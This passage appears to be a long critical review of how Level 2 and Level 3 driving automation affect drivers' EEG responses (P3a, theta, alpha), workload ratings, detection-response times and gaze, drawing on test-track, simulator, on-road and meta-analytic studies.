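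Even if Level 3 differs significantly from manual driving and Level 2 doesn't, Level 3 may not differ significantly from Level 2. Suppose sleepiness rose by 0.5 points at Level 2 and by 0.8 at Level 3. The first rise might just miss significance and the second just reach it, yet the 0.3-point difference between them could easily be noise. The paper's title, which describes fatigue and underload as "further pronounced" at Level 3, depends on the direct comparison between Level 2 and Level 3.

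The abstract of the P3a paper matches its tests better, since it compares each automated drive only with manual driving. Elsewhere the wording is broader than the measurements support. An early version concludes that drivers at Level 2 and Level 3 "pay less attention to their environment". The revision is more cautious and refers to the resources drivers allocate to environmental information. Even this is broad for an experiment that used irrelevant sounds played through headphones. Nobody tracked eye movements, so the drivers may have watched the track just as closely in all three drives.

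### What else differed between the drives

The participants had driven manually for nearly 20 years on average but had never used an automated car, and some told the researchers that the novelty might have affected them. Excitement could leave less attention for the sounds, making the P3a smaller at both levels, and could also keep the Level 2 ratings high. Since only the experienced Tesla owners in the Dutch study rated Level 2 far below manual driving, the similar ratings on the Bosch track may reflect the participants' inexperience with automation more than Level 2 itself.

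Novelty is less of a problem for comparing Level 2 with Level 3, because both were new to the drivers and the order of the drives varied. If anything, novelty may have hidden a difference between the two levels. After a month of use, drivers might have stopped worrying about Level 2 or learned to distrust it.

The headphones were the same in every drive, so they can't explain the differences on their own, but they may have affected manual driving more. They were a noise-cancelling model, although Figalová and colleagues don't mention whether they used that function. Drivers partly judge their speed by engine and tyre noise, and participants had to keep to set speeds on the track. With less of this noise to go on, they may have had to check the speedometer more often, which would make manual driving harder than usual.

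The instructions are a harder case because they are also what the experiment was testing. The car drove identically at both levels, so apart from the drift and chance, only the driver's understanding of the role can explain the lower ratings at Level 3. This is a strength of the design, because in ordinary traffic a Level 3 car would also drive better than a Level 2 car, and nobody could tell whether the driver was responding to the new role or to the smoother ride.

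However, drivers who had just been invited to relax and enjoy the ride may have reported feeling relaxed because it seemed to be the right answer. The physical demand ratings give some reason to suspect this. Drivers had almost nothing to do with their hands and feet at either level, yet they rated physical demand at 4.9 at Level 2 and 2.2 at Level 3. They may have held their hands ready near the wheel at Level 2, which is tiring, or they may have given similar answers to all six questions, based on a general impression of how demanding the drive was supposed to be. The instruction to relax also goes beyond what SAE International requires at Level 3, where the driver must remain receptive to a takeover request.

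The clearest flaw in the comparison between the levels is that the drift happened only at Level 2. A driver who had seen the car leave its path then had ten minutes to wonder whether it would happen again. This seems to have affected the ratings. Performance and frustration, the scales that a failure should affect most, are the two on which Level 3 differed significantly from Level 2 but not from manual driving. A driver who missed the drift and saw the safety driver correct it had good reason to give a poor performance rating. The drift is a less convincing explanation for mental demand and effort, because both were also higher in manual driving, where there was no fault, than at Level 3.

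Comparing the EEG from the first blocks of the Level 2 and Level 3 drives would avoid this problem and isolate the effect of the instructions. The drift came in the second of the three blocks of sounds, so the first block at Level 2 was free of it. The comparison would be noisier, because it would use only a third of the sounds. Figalová and colleagues have put their data online, so other researchers could try this and also run the missing test between the two levels.

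Finally, few people with a Level 3 car would sit and do nothing, as participants did in the experiment. In the simulator study *Driving with an L3 – motorway chauffeur*, Wörle and Metz (2020) let 31 people bring whatever they liked to six drives with a Level 3 system. The participants spent an average of 80% of the automated time on other activities, especially using their smartphones, and spent less time on them only when tired. A driver absorbed in messages might have a higher load and be less sleepy than the participants on the Bosch track. The low load and greater sleepiness that Figalová and colleagues found may therefore describe an idle Level 3 driver better than a typical one.

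### Professional drivers with a tablet

An earlier simulator experiment compared the two levels with drivers who did have something else to do. In *Task load of professional drivers during level 2 and 3 automated driving*, Bieg, Daniilidou and colleagues (2020) tested 31 professional drivers, mostly long-distance, in a stationary mock-up of a truck cab. Hans-Joachim Bieg later worked on the test-track experiment. The researchers didn't include a manual drive for comparison or measure EEG. They recorded heart rate and skin conductance but left them out of the paper.

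Each participant had 50 minutes of automated driving at each level. This included ten minutes with no other task, ten minutes answering quiz questions aloud and ten minutes answering them on a tablet. A small green rectangle appeared on the road scene three times in each of these periods, and the driver had to press a button on the steering wheel as quickly as possible. At Level 2 the rectangle appeared without warning, like a silent failure of the automation. At Level 3 a sound and a bright blue light announced it ten seconds in advance, like a takeover request. The experimenters explained this difference to the drivers and asked them to prioritize responding to the rectangle over answering the quiz.

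At Level 3, between 77% and 90% of the drivers responded to all three rectangles, depending on the task. At Level 2, at most 63% did. With the tablet at Level 2, only two of the 31 drivers responded to all three according to the paper's discussion section, but the results section gives 11%, which would be three or four drivers.

The best Level 2 result is similar to the result on the Bosch track, where 20% of drivers missed the drift. If drivers had the same chance of catching each rectangle, a 63% chance of catching all three means that they missed about 14% of them. The similarity may be a coincidence, because a rectangle on a screen and a car moving sideways are very different signals, but in both cases instructed drivers missed a noticeable share of events.

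The warning explains the better detection at Level 3, since eye tracking of 23 participants showed that they looked at the road slightly less at that level. With the tablet, they looked at the road only about 30% of the time, and the difference between the levels was about 9 percentage points. Using the tablet reduced the time spent looking at the road by 36 points at Level 2, where drivers were responsible for watching it, and by 34 points at Level 3, where they weren't.

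Yet drivers rated their workload lower at Level 3 on the Driving Activity Load Index, a questionnaire similar to the NASA-TLX but designed for driving. The difference was significant with the tablet quiz. This agrees with the ratings from the test track, in a different setting and with much more experienced drivers. In the simulator, though, the lower rating went with only a small change in where drivers looked, so a driver who reports that supervising is harder work isn't necessarily supervising well.

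Bieg and colleagues suggest that people absorbed in a task misjudge how long they have looked away, and that they have unrealistic ideas about how often a system fails or how easily they would notice. Missing a rectangle had no consequences, so nothing corrected those ideas. This could be a weakness of the simulator, where the drivers had little reason to worry, but such ideas also go uncorrected on most days with a good Level 2 system.

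## Why do EEG studies disagree about the effect of automation?

On the Bosch test track, Figalová and colleagues found that the P3a, the brain's response to unexpected sounds, was larger in manual driving than at Level 2 or Level 3. If driving uses up attention, the P3a should be larger in automated driving, because a driver who hands over the steering has more attention to spare. Figalová and colleagues contrast their result with four earlier studies which, by their summary, found the P3a largest in a stationary car, smaller in automated driving and smallest in manual driving. But only one of the four compared all three conditions, and one didn't involve a car.

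### What the earlier studies compared

*Event-related potentials and secondary task performance during simulated driving* (Wester, Böcker and colleagues, 2008) compared steering a simulated car with not driving. *Steering Demands Diminish the Early-P3, Late-P3 and RON Components* (Scheer, Bülthoff and Chuang, 2016) had people use a joystick to keep a rotating line level instead of steering a car. *Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving* (Van der Heiden, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) included stationary, automated and manual conditions. *The effect of cognitive load on auditory susceptibility during automated driving* (Van der Heiden and colleagues, 2021) compared automated driving with and without an extra task.

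| Study | People | Larger P3a | Smaller P3a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wester and colleagues | 20 | Not driving | Steering a simulated car |
| Scheer and colleagues | 24 | Watching a recording of the steering task | Steering |
| Van der Heiden and colleagues (2018) | 18 | Looking at a still picture of the road (10.3 µV), then watching a video of a drive (7.8 µV) | Driving in a simulator (6.2 µV) |
| Van der Heiden and colleagues (2021) | 24 | Simulated automated driving | The same with a spoken task |
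| Figalová and colleagues, test track | 30 | Manual driving | Level 2 and Level 3 |

The "automated" drive in the 2018 study was a video of an experimenter driving the simulator. Participants kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the screen, but nothing they did affected the car. The P3a was 1.6 microvolts larger during the video than in manual driving, a barely significant difference (p = .048). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported effect size of 0.51, runs from almost zero to about 3.2 microvolts. The difference between manual driving and the still picture was much clearer (d = 1.21). In the study by Wester and colleagues, the difference between driving and not driving was larger still (d = 1.8) among the ten people who ignored the sounds.

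The earlier studies therefore give good evidence that driving reduces the P3a compared with doing nothing. They give much weaker evidence of a difference between manual and automated driving, and it is on this comparison that the test-track results conflict with theirs. The test-track result for Level 2 was about as marginal, in the opposite direction, so chance could explain part of the conflict, although the result for Level 3 was stronger.

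The P3a was also several times larger in the 2018 simulator study than on the track, probably because the methods differed. The simulator researchers measured voltages relative to electrodes behind the ears. The track researchers measured them relative to the average of all the electrodes, and subtracting that average removes part of any response that spreads widely over the scalp. The track drivers also heard the same 30 noises nine times each, and Scheer and colleagues cite evidence that the P3a shrinks when familiar sounds are repeated. These differences affect the size of the response in every condition, so they don't explain why the order of the conditions changed.

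### A simulator study with larger responses in manual driving

Figalová and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because simulators don't fully reproduce real driving, but this can't be the whole explanation. According to van der Heiden and colleagues (2018), Wester's doctoral thesis found that manual driving reduced the P3a both on a real road and in a simulator. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) reports larger brain responses in manual driving than at Level 2, also in a simulator.

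Solís-Marcos and colleagues had 20 people aged 22 to 34 drive the same rural road six times, for about five minutes each. None had used driving automation before. They drove three times manually and three times at Level 2, at 70 km/h, 120 km/h and a speed they found comfortable. The experimenters warned them that the automation was not fully reliable and told them to always monitor it. The car occasionally strayed slightly, and the driver could correct it or wait for it to recover. One of two tones sounded every second, and drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever they heard the higher one, which came up 20% of the time.

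The brain's response to the higher tones was smaller at Level 2, although drivers rated Level 2 as less mentally demanding. The N1, an earlier response linked to perceiving a sound, did not change, which suggests that automation affected how the brain evaluated the tones rather than whether it registered them. Drivers responded correctly more than 98% of the time in every condition, with average reaction times between 363 and 377 milliseconds. The smaller brain response had no visible effect on performance, perhaps because the task was too easy. Speed affected the ratings of mental demand but not the EEG. When drivers could choose their speed, they chose similar speeds in manual driving (99 km/h) and at Level 2 (96 km/h).

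Over the six drives, the brain response shrank and drivers felt sleepier. But this change over time doesn't explain the difference between the modes, because the order of the drives was random, with no more than two automated drives in a row, and drivers did not rate themselves sleepier at Level 2. Solís-Marcos and colleagues suggest instead that attentional capacity may have shrunk to match the lower demand, as underload theory proposes, or that drivers may have made less effort. They acknowledge that the steady performance on the tones gives no sign of reduced attentional efficiency.

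The study measured the P3b to sounds that drivers had to respond to, whereas the track study measured the P3a to sounds they could ignore, so it isn't a direct replication of the test-track result. Its result also seems to come from fewer than 20 drivers. The paper gives an F value of 5.181 and a partial eta squared (η²) of 0.245. Since η² = F/(F + df) when two conditions are compared, the degrees of freedom (df) must be 16, which means 17 drivers.

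The way the response was measured could also have made it look larger during manual driving. Solís-Marcos and colleagues took each person's highest peak between 250 and 400 milliseconds across several electrodes. Random noise tends to raise the highest peak, so if steering left more noise in the recordings, it would have inflated the response. The test-track study averaged the voltage over a fixed period, which avoids this bias.

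### Do driving and listening compete for attention?

If driving and listening compete for the same limited resources, a harder drive should produce a smaller P3a. Driving reduces the P3a compared with looking at a still picture. In the joystick experiment by Scheer and colleagues, more people showed a reduction when steering was hard than when it was easy, although a few showed one only when it was easy.

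However, the P3a doesn't seem to track small differences in difficulty. In the 2021 study by van der Heiden and colleagues, participants heard a noun and either repeated it or thought of a verb for its use, such as "cut" for "knife". Both tasks reduced the P3a, but the harder one did not reduce it further. Janssen, Schutte and Kenemans added a condition in which people only listened to the noun in *Does level of cognitive load affect susceptibility?* (2024). They concluded that having to answer aloud affected the P3a but the level of cognitive load did not. Speaking and steering both require people to prepare and make movements, so the P3a may fall when people act rather than when they think hard. This would fit the earlier driving studies but not the test-track results, where the P3a was largest when drivers were doing the most.

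Figalová, Pollatos and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Drivers' Mental Workload*, varied mental load during manual driving. In a simulator, 23 people saw a new speed sign every 20 seconds and had to drive at the speed on either the current sign or the one two signs earlier. Remembering the earlier signs raised their workload ratings from 42 to 58 out of 100. The paper reports that it also reduced the P3a, but the printed averages show an increase, from 1.429 to 2.471 microvolts. The standard deviation for the harder version is also printed as 2.471, so one of the two is probably a copying error. Even if the P3a did fall, the evidence is weak, because the printed p-value of .033 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about .066.

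If easy driving leaves plenty of spare attention, the P3a might not differ between manual and automated driving. But this can't explain why the P3a was larger in manual driving on the track.

Competition could explain the track result if being driven took more attention than steering. A pattern across the studies fits this idea. In the experiments by Scheer and colleagues and by van der Heiden and colleagues in 2018, people had a larger P3a when they watched a recording than when they steered. In the simulator of Solís-Marcos and colleagues and on the test track, people were in charge of automation or might have to take over from it, and their responses were smaller than in manual driving. People who can't intervene may stop following the road closely, whereas those who might have to may keep watching and use more attention than they realise. But drivers on the track rated Level 3 as the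 least demanding, which counts against this explanation. With only two studies on each side, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

### Ignoring sounds or listening for them

Drivers might deliberately withdraw attention from the outside world once they no longer have to steer. This fits the small P3a at Level 3 on the track, where the experimenters had invited drivers to relax. It fits Level 2 less well, because drivers had to supervise constantly but their P3a was nearly as small. Withdrawal should also produce a small P3a in a stationary simulator, where people have no more reason to listen than in an automated car, but the P3a was largest there.

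The results of Solís-Marcos and colleagues are also hard to explain by deliberate withdrawal. Their participants had to respond to the tones as quickly and accurately as possible, so they had a reason to keep listening in both modes. A general drop in effort fits those results better than a decision to ignore the tones.

The P3a could also be larger in manual driving because outside sounds are relevant to someone who is steering. This effect should be smaller in a simulator, where no real traffic can approach. This explanation fits the results from both the test track and the earlier simulator studies.

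Relevance doesn't explain every result. If it were the main influence, the P3a should have been larger when driving on a real road than when not driving, but Wester found that it was smaller. Competition for attention might have outweighed relevance in that case. Relevance also doesn't explain the results of Solís-Marcos and colleagues, because the tones were equally relevant in both modes.

A stronger test would compare responses to different kinds of sound, because relevance should increase the response to a siren more than the response to a laugh. The track study averaged the responses to all its sounds, so its published results can't show whether any one kind produced the effect.

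### Button presses, novelty and boredom

Some studies used an active oddball task and others a passive one. In the 2018 study by van der Heiden and colleagues, half the participants pressed a button when they heard rare beeps. Their P3a to other unexpected noises averaged 9.6 microvolts, compared with 6.6 for the other half, who had no button to press. Listening for one sound seems to make people more responsive to others. But the ranking of the three driving conditions by P3a did not differ significantly between the groups, although with nine people in each, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

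The type of task can't explain why the track result was reversed, because drivers on the track could ignore the sounds, as could everyone in the joystick experiment and half the participants in the studies by Wester and colleagues and by van der Heiden and colleagues. But it could help explain why Solís-Marcos and colleagues, who measured the response to tones that required a button press, got a different result from other simulator researchers.

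If the novelty of automation reduced the P3a on the track, the response should have been smaller in the first automated drive than in the second, whichever level came first. Figalová and colleagues varied the order, so they could check this in their data. The participants in the 2018 study watched four blocks of video, which was probably less exciting than a first ride in a self-driving car. But novelty seems a poor explanation for the results of Solís-Marcos and colleagues. Their drivers were also new to automation, but had practised beforehand, and their sleepiness ratings averaged between "neither alert nor sleepy" and "some signs of sleepiness".

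Bored people may welcome the sounds as a distraction, which would explain the large P3a with the still picture. Drivers at Level 3 on the track had nothing to do for 17 minutes, so their P3a should also have been large, but it was smallest in that condition. Boredom can also make people drowsy, which reduces the P3a, so boredom could explain a change in either direction unless researchers separate the two effects.

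None of these explanations fits all the results. Steering probably reduces the P3a compared with having nothing to do. The difference between steering and being driven is smaller, and its direction may depend on what people believe they have to do while the car drives itself.

### Theta while driving and while watching a replay

Studies of frontal theta, which can rise with either mental effort or drowsiness, also conflict. On the test track, theta made up a smaller share of the EEG at Level 3 than in manual driving, but Scanlon and colleagues found higher theta under automation in their hour-long simulator study.

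*Neural signatures of engagement in driving* (Li, Kambara and Koike, 2025) compared driving with watching the same drive. Eleven people drove the Monza racing circuit in a simulator for about 15 to 20 minutes. After resting for 5 to 10 minutes, they watched a replay with their hands on their knees, monitoring it as if they were supervising an automated car. The images were identical, so any difference in the EEG should come from what the person was doing rather than what they saw.

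Frontal theta was higher while people drove, as on the test track. If theta reflected effort, the difference should be larger on bends than on straights, and Li and colleagues report larger differences between driving and watching in the harder sections. If theta reflected drowsiness, it should have been higher during the replay, which came later in the session, but it was lower. Effort may therefore influence theta more during a short drive, and drowsiness more during a long one, which could explain why the hour-long study found the opposite.

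The manual drive always came first, so participants already knew every bend when they watched the replay. They also moved their arms and eyes more while driving, especially on bends, and some of the resulting artefacts may have remained in the EEG recordings after cleaning. Racing at Monza probably takes far more effort than driving round a test track at 50 km/h. Li and colleagues acknowledge that watching a replay doesn't fully reproduce supervising a Level 2 car or being ready to take over at Level 3.

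The alpha results don't match those from the track. Li and colleagues found more alpha over the back of the head during manual driving, which they interpret as the brain filtering out irrelevant information. On the track, alpha's share was higher at Level 3. But the electrode there was at the front of the head, so the two results may reflect different processes.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

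A simple first step would be to show people the same automated drive in a simulator twice, once as a recording and once as a live drive in which they might have to correct the car. If responsibility for the car reduces the P3a, it should be smaller in the live drive even though the images and sounds are the same.

A fuller experiment would test the same people in manual driving, at Level 2 and at Level 3, both on a test track and in a simulator that reproduces it. It would have to use the same sounds, electrodes and data cleaning throughout, so that researchers could change one factor at a time.

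| Explanation | Change or comparison | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for attention | Add easy or hard mental arithmetic, with no spoken answers | Harder arithmetic reduces the P3a in every mode |
| Deliberate withdrawal | Tell drivers that some of the noises matter | The P3a increases mainly under automation |
| Relevance to steering | Compare horns and sirens with laughter and animal noises | Traffic sounds gain most in manual driving, especially in the real car |
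| Novelty | Test drivers again after several weeks of using automation | The gap between manual and automated driving narrows |
| Boredom | Compare the start and end of each automated drive | The P3a grows if drivers welcome the sounds, and shrinks if they become drowsy |

The experiment would also need many more drivers than earlier studies had. Suppose the average gap between manual and automated driving is 0.4 standard deviations of the drivers' individual gaps. Detecting it with 80% power takes about (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.4², or 49 drivers. To test whether a new instruction removes the gap, researchers must subtract the gap with the instruction from the gap without it. If the noise in the two gaps is independent, subtracting them multiplies the noise by √2 and doubles the number of drivers needed to 98, more than three times as many as took part on the Bosch track. Detecting the effect of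 an instruction that only halved the gap would take nearly 400.

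## What do measurements on public roads show?

In two projects, one with 71 drivers and one with 30, researchers at the University of Utah recorded EEG on interstate highways during both manual and Level 2 driving. They found little or no change in theta or alpha power. The results appear in at least seven publications, so counting papers instead of drivers would overstate the evidence.

### Seventy-one drivers on two interstates

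*This is your brain on autopilot* (McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues, 2023; published online in 2021) is the main EEG paper on the larger project. The 71 drivers were aged 21 to 64, and none had used Level 2 before. Each drove one or more of four cars (a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo) on different days, for 192 sessions in all. A session had four drives of about 20 minutes, one in manual mode and one at Level 2 on each of two interstates near Salt Lake City. I-15 is straight and busy, with about 175,000 vehicles a day, while I-80 winds through mountains and carries about 19,000.

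McDonnell and colleagues used only three scalp electrodes, at Fz, Cz and Pz. They measured theta at Fz as a sign of workload and alpha at Pz as a sign of visual engagement, with lower alpha meaning more engagement. Neither differed detectably between manual driving and Level 2. For theta, the test of automation gave χ² = 0.20 (p = .65). This statistic measures how much including automation improves a model's fit to the data, and it would average 1 if automation had no effect.

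Since a non-significant result can't show that there is no effect, McDonnell and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without an effect, and these favoured no effect in both bands. A rough formula shows how strong such evidence could be for theta:

Bayes factor for no effect ≈ √n × e^(−χ²/2)

If n is 71, the number of drivers, the result is about 8, so the data are about eight times as probable if automation has no effect as if it has one. If n is 768, the number of planned drives, the result is about 25. The formula assumes that large effects were plausible beforehand, so the result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

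To check the equipment, participants sat with their eyes closed for four minutes, and their alpha rose as expected. In the second Utah project, alpha was about four times as high with eyes closed as during driving (7.09 against 1.74 µV²/Hz). Detecting a difference this large doesn't prove that the recording could detect a change of 5%, and the check didn't test theta. It also doesn't show that alpha tracks cognitive load, because closing the eyes raises alpha without making the task easier.

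### Heartbeats and button presses

*No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving* covers heart rate, heart rate variability and DRT results from the same 71 people. Lohani and colleagues measured variability as the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD), which tends to fall as mental demands rise. If R₁, R₂, … Rₙ are the times between heartbeats,

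RMSSD = √[Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ)² / (n − 1)]

For example, intervals of 800, 830 and 810 milliseconds differ by 30 and 20, which gives an RMSSD of about 25 milliseconds.

Automation had no significant effect on heart rate (p = .82), RMSSD (p = .19) or DRT response time (p = .10). The Bayes factors for an effect were 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0002, respectively. The last of these means that the response times were 5,000 times as probable under the model without automation. Lohani and colleagues call these results extreme evidence for no difference.

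That overstates the case, because the rival model included a general effect of automation and also allowed that effect to differ between age groups, between the four cars, and between combinations of age and car. In total it had eight extra effects, and a Bayes factor penalises a model for each unnecessary one. If all eight contributed equally to the factor of 5,000, the evidence against each would be only about 3 to 1 (2.9 to the eighth power is roughly 5,000), which Lohani and colleagues would classify as anecdotal.

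The response times look less equal than the Bayes factor suggests. Drivers were slower at Level 2 in seven of the eight combinations of age group and car, and the average difference across all eight was 14 milliseconds. The 95% confidence interval for that average, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 3 milliseconds faster to 30 milliseconds slower.

The heart results have a different weakness. Lohani and colleagues subtracted a baseline from each drive's heart data, but they took it from the first two minutes of that drive, when the driver was apparently already in the mode being tested. If Level 2 calmed drivers from the first minute, the subtraction would have removed that effect.

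### What the 2020 report found in the same data

An earlier analysis of the same 71 drivers helps with this problem because it used heart data without the subtraction. *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020), written for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road safety charity, also found no effect on the heart but found small differences in alpha and the DRT.

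| Measure | Manual | Level 2 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha power at Pz | 2.35 | 2.24 | .049 |
| DRT response time | 474 ms | 486 ms | .038 |
| DRT signals detected | 96% | 95% | <.001 |
| Heart rate, beats per minute | 73.6 | 73.5 | .68 |
| RMSSD | 27.0 ms | 27.1 ms | .85 |

Strayer and colleagues concluded that drivers paid slightly more attention to the road at Level 2, which left less for the detection response task (DRT). Drivers also reported feeling more nervous and more excited. But automation accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in alpha and response time, and 2% of the variation in detection rate.

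The 2020 report and the later papers have similar numbers, although their conclusions sound contradictory. For response time, the p-value rose from .038 to .10 after Lohani and colleagues averaged the two interstates and treated outliers differently. For alpha, p was .049, but the rough formula gives a Bayes factor between 1.2 (with 71 drivers) and 3.8 (with the 678 usable recordings) in favour of no effect. In a large data set, a just-significant result can still be weak evidence for no effect.

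The detection rate is harder to dismiss. Lohani and colleagues didn't test it in 2021 because nearly everyone detected about 95% of signals or more, but it had shown the clearest difference of any measure in 2020. In that year, drivers missed about five signals in 100 at Level 2 and four in manual driving, a tiny but fairly consistent difference.

### Before and after six weeks of commuting

New users might stay attentive because automation is novel. McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024) tested this in *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0* by recording 30 new users on the same two interstates before and after at least six weeks of commuting in a Level 2 car. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) gives the detailed results. Each pair of figures below lists manual driving first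 and Level 2 second.

| Road and session | DRT response time (ms) | Theta at Fz (µV²/Hz) | Alpha at Pz (µV²/Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-15, before practice | 431, 476 | 3.11, 3.07 | 1.85, 1.81 |
| I-15, after practice | 419, 439 | 2.98, 3.19 | 1.71, 1.77 |
| I-80, before practice | 435, 483 | 2.99, 2.87 | 1.65, 1.71 |
| I-80, after practice | 434, 479 | 3.24, 2.96 | 1.73, 1.69 |

Responses were about 40 milliseconds slower at Level 2. With practice, the gap on the straight interstate shrank from 45 to 20 milliseconds, but on the mountain road it hardly changed. Theta and alpha didn't differ significantly between modes (p = .99 for theta and .63 for alpha) or between sessions.

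Strayer and colleagues conclude that the DRT is more sensitive than EEG, but part of the contrast comes from how they analysed the data. The EEG models used one average per drive, or fewer than 230 values for each band, while the response time model used more than 55,000 individual button presses. That model allowed for some drivers responding more slowly than others in general, but not for automation slowing some drivers more than others. This omission makes the p-values for response time too small, and casts doubt on the finding that practice had different effects on the two roads (p = .02). The finding that drivers responded more slowly overall at Level 2 is more secure, because they also detected fewer signals, and that analysis seems to have used one value per drive (p < .001, d = 0.42).

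Strayer and colleagues interpret slower responses as a sign of both higher workload and more attention to the road. Before practice, both can be true, since a new user who watches the car closely is also working hard. The faster responses on I-15 after practice could mean that drivers had learned to supervise with less effort, which would be good, or that they were supervising less, which would be bad. A change in alpha might have helped to decide between these explanations, but the study found no change.

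Most of the cars issued a warning if the driver didn't apply enough force to the steering wheel, and the Cadillac did so if the driver looked away from the road. Among drivers who received any warnings, the number of warnings in the commute videos rose over the weeks (p = .002). This suggests that drivers supervised the cars less closely over time, although some may have learned that they could ignore a warning for a few seconds without consequences.

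### Is the load really equal?

The EEG results could mean that manual driving and Level 2 demand the same effort. They could also mean that theta and alpha are not sensitive enough to show a difference, or that drivers under observation supervise unusually well.

Noise alone is a poor explanation for the alpha result. From the figures in the 2020 report, the 95% confidence interval for the change in alpha at Level 2 runs from no change to a fall of about 9%, so a large change in either direction is unlikely. Alpha was also sensitive enough to show a modest difference between roads. It was about 3% lower on I-80, a winding mountain road, than on I-15 among the 71 drivers, and slightly lower there among the 30. This comparison is a more useful check of sensitivity than closing the eyes because the change is small and happened during real driving. However, I-80 also required more steering and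 different eye movements, so the lower alpha may not reflect mental effort.

Among the 30 drivers, theta didn't distinguish the mountain road from the straight one, although responses to the DRT were slower on the mountain road. Theta also didn't differ significantly between driving and the N-back, a memory task they did in the parked car (3.05 vs. 2.80 µV²/Hz, p = .18). Strayer and colleagues say this comparison confirms that theta is sensitive to driving demands, but a non-significant difference can't confirm that. Both tasks may have been equally demanding.

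Their better evidence is that theta was lower when participants did only the DRT in the parked car. The size of that difference is uncertain, because the printed averages (2.00 parked and 3.05 driving) would give a t-value of about 5.7, not the published 2.95. The printed alpha average for the parked DRT is also 2.00, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. Some of the extra theta could also come from movement, because drivers move their eyes, neck and arms more on an interstate than in a parked car.

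Frontal theta can respond to cognitive load on the road. *Using electroencephalography to analyse drivers' different cognitive workload characteristics* found in an on-road experiment that theta was higher when drivers also had to do mental arithmetic. But arithmetic adds a task to driving, whereas automation replaces one task with another. If supervising takes as much planning and checking as steering, theta could stay level even though the driver is doing something quite different.

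The drivers' behaviour is the hardest of these possibilities to rule out, because few people would daydream much under the study conditions. Participants had to be sober, have slept for at least six hours and have had no recent at-fault accident, and they took a defensive driving course. In the 30-driver project they also had an hour and a half of training on the car. The 71 drivers were told to keep their hands on the wheel and monitor the road. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drivers Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* reports that they couldn't use their phones or do anything else distracting, and that a researcher sat beside them. For most of each drive, a motor buzzed against the driver's arm every few seconds.

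The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* advises interpreting its results in light of the drivers' training and supervision, and notes that many owners never learn the full limits of their systems. Lohani and colleagues point out that the researcher was present in both modes, so any effect of that presence was constant. However, it could still bias the comparison if being watched prevents more inattention at Level 2 than in manual driving. It may do so because a lapse of attention soon shows in manual driving but can go unnoticed for some time at Level 2.

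In the second project, novelty was less of a problem because the drivers knew the car well after six weeks. Their EEG still didn't differ between modes, but the researcher was again in the passenger seat, so being observed could still have affected them.

During the commutes, the drivers were alone except for a camera. Strayer and colleagues found that the drivers texted more as the weeks passed, whether or not the automation was on. They texted more at Level 2 than when they chose to drive manually, but not significantly more than on days when the researchers had told them to leave the automation off. The comparison with the assigned manual days is fairer, because drivers tended to choose manual driving in bad traffic or weather, when they would also put the phone down. It gives little sign that automation itself caused the texting. Nobody recorded EEG on these trips, so the comparison doesn't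 settle what happened to the drivers' attention.

Together, the Utah results make it unlikely that a new, rested and supervised driver becomes much less engaged within 20 minutes of switching to Level 2. The DRT results suggest that supervising the system may even take slightly more effort than driving. A simpler explanation is also possible, because participants pressed the button against the steering wheel, and someone who holds the wheel loosely may take a few milliseconds longer to press it.

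### Pooling 41 studies

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies comparing manual driving with Level 2, 19 in real vehicles and 22 in simulators. It reports each result as a standardised mean change, which can be read like Cohen's d. A positive value means the measure was higher in manual driving than at Level 2.

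| Outcome | Pooled difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Load, all measures | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| Load, questionnaires | 0.23 | −0.04 to 0.49 |
| Load, physiological measures | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.12 |
| Load, behavioural measures | −0.13 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Looking away from the road | −0.51 | −0.73 to −0.29 |
| Non-driving tasks, all studies | −0.28 | −0.51 to −0.05 |
| Non-driving tasks, simulators | −0.76 | −1.03 to −0.48 |
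| Non-driving tasks, on the road | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.07 |

The overall estimate for load is close to zero, and its interval excludes even a small effect of 0.2. But it averages results that differ significantly by type of measure (p < .001). Questionnaires lean towards higher load in manual driving, while behavioural measures, nearly all of them DRT response times, show slightly higher load at Level 2. Saying that Level 2 feels slightly easier or no different, and slows responses a little, would be more accurate than saying it has no effect.

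The questionnaire results also varied more between studies than chance would explain. Vasta and Biondi report that Kim and colleagues (2023) found higher ratings at Level 2 and attributed them to the demands of supervising for a long time, but that study had only eight drivers. In Stapel and colleagues' Dutch study, ratings depended on experience with the car. Vasta and Biondi also found that drivers rated manual driving as clearly more demanding (0.58) in the five studies where they had a non-driving task in both modes. Without such a task, the ratings hardly differed (0.06). Automation may therefore bring drivers little relief unless they are also doing something else.

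The strongest finding is that drivers looked less at the road and more elsewhere at Level 2. The effect didn't differ significantly between roads and simulators, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias. The increase was largest for glances at the instrument panel (0.66), where a driver may be checking whether the automation is still on, so it isn't necessarily all neglect. Glances to other off-road areas increased less (0.40).

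The finding on non-driving tasks is weaker than the abstract suggests. It comes mostly from three simulator samples, and the on-road result isn't significant. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, so some null results may have gone unpublished. Vasta and Biondi found the same pattern for load, but it is less worrying there because adding unpublished null results would only bring the average closer to zero.

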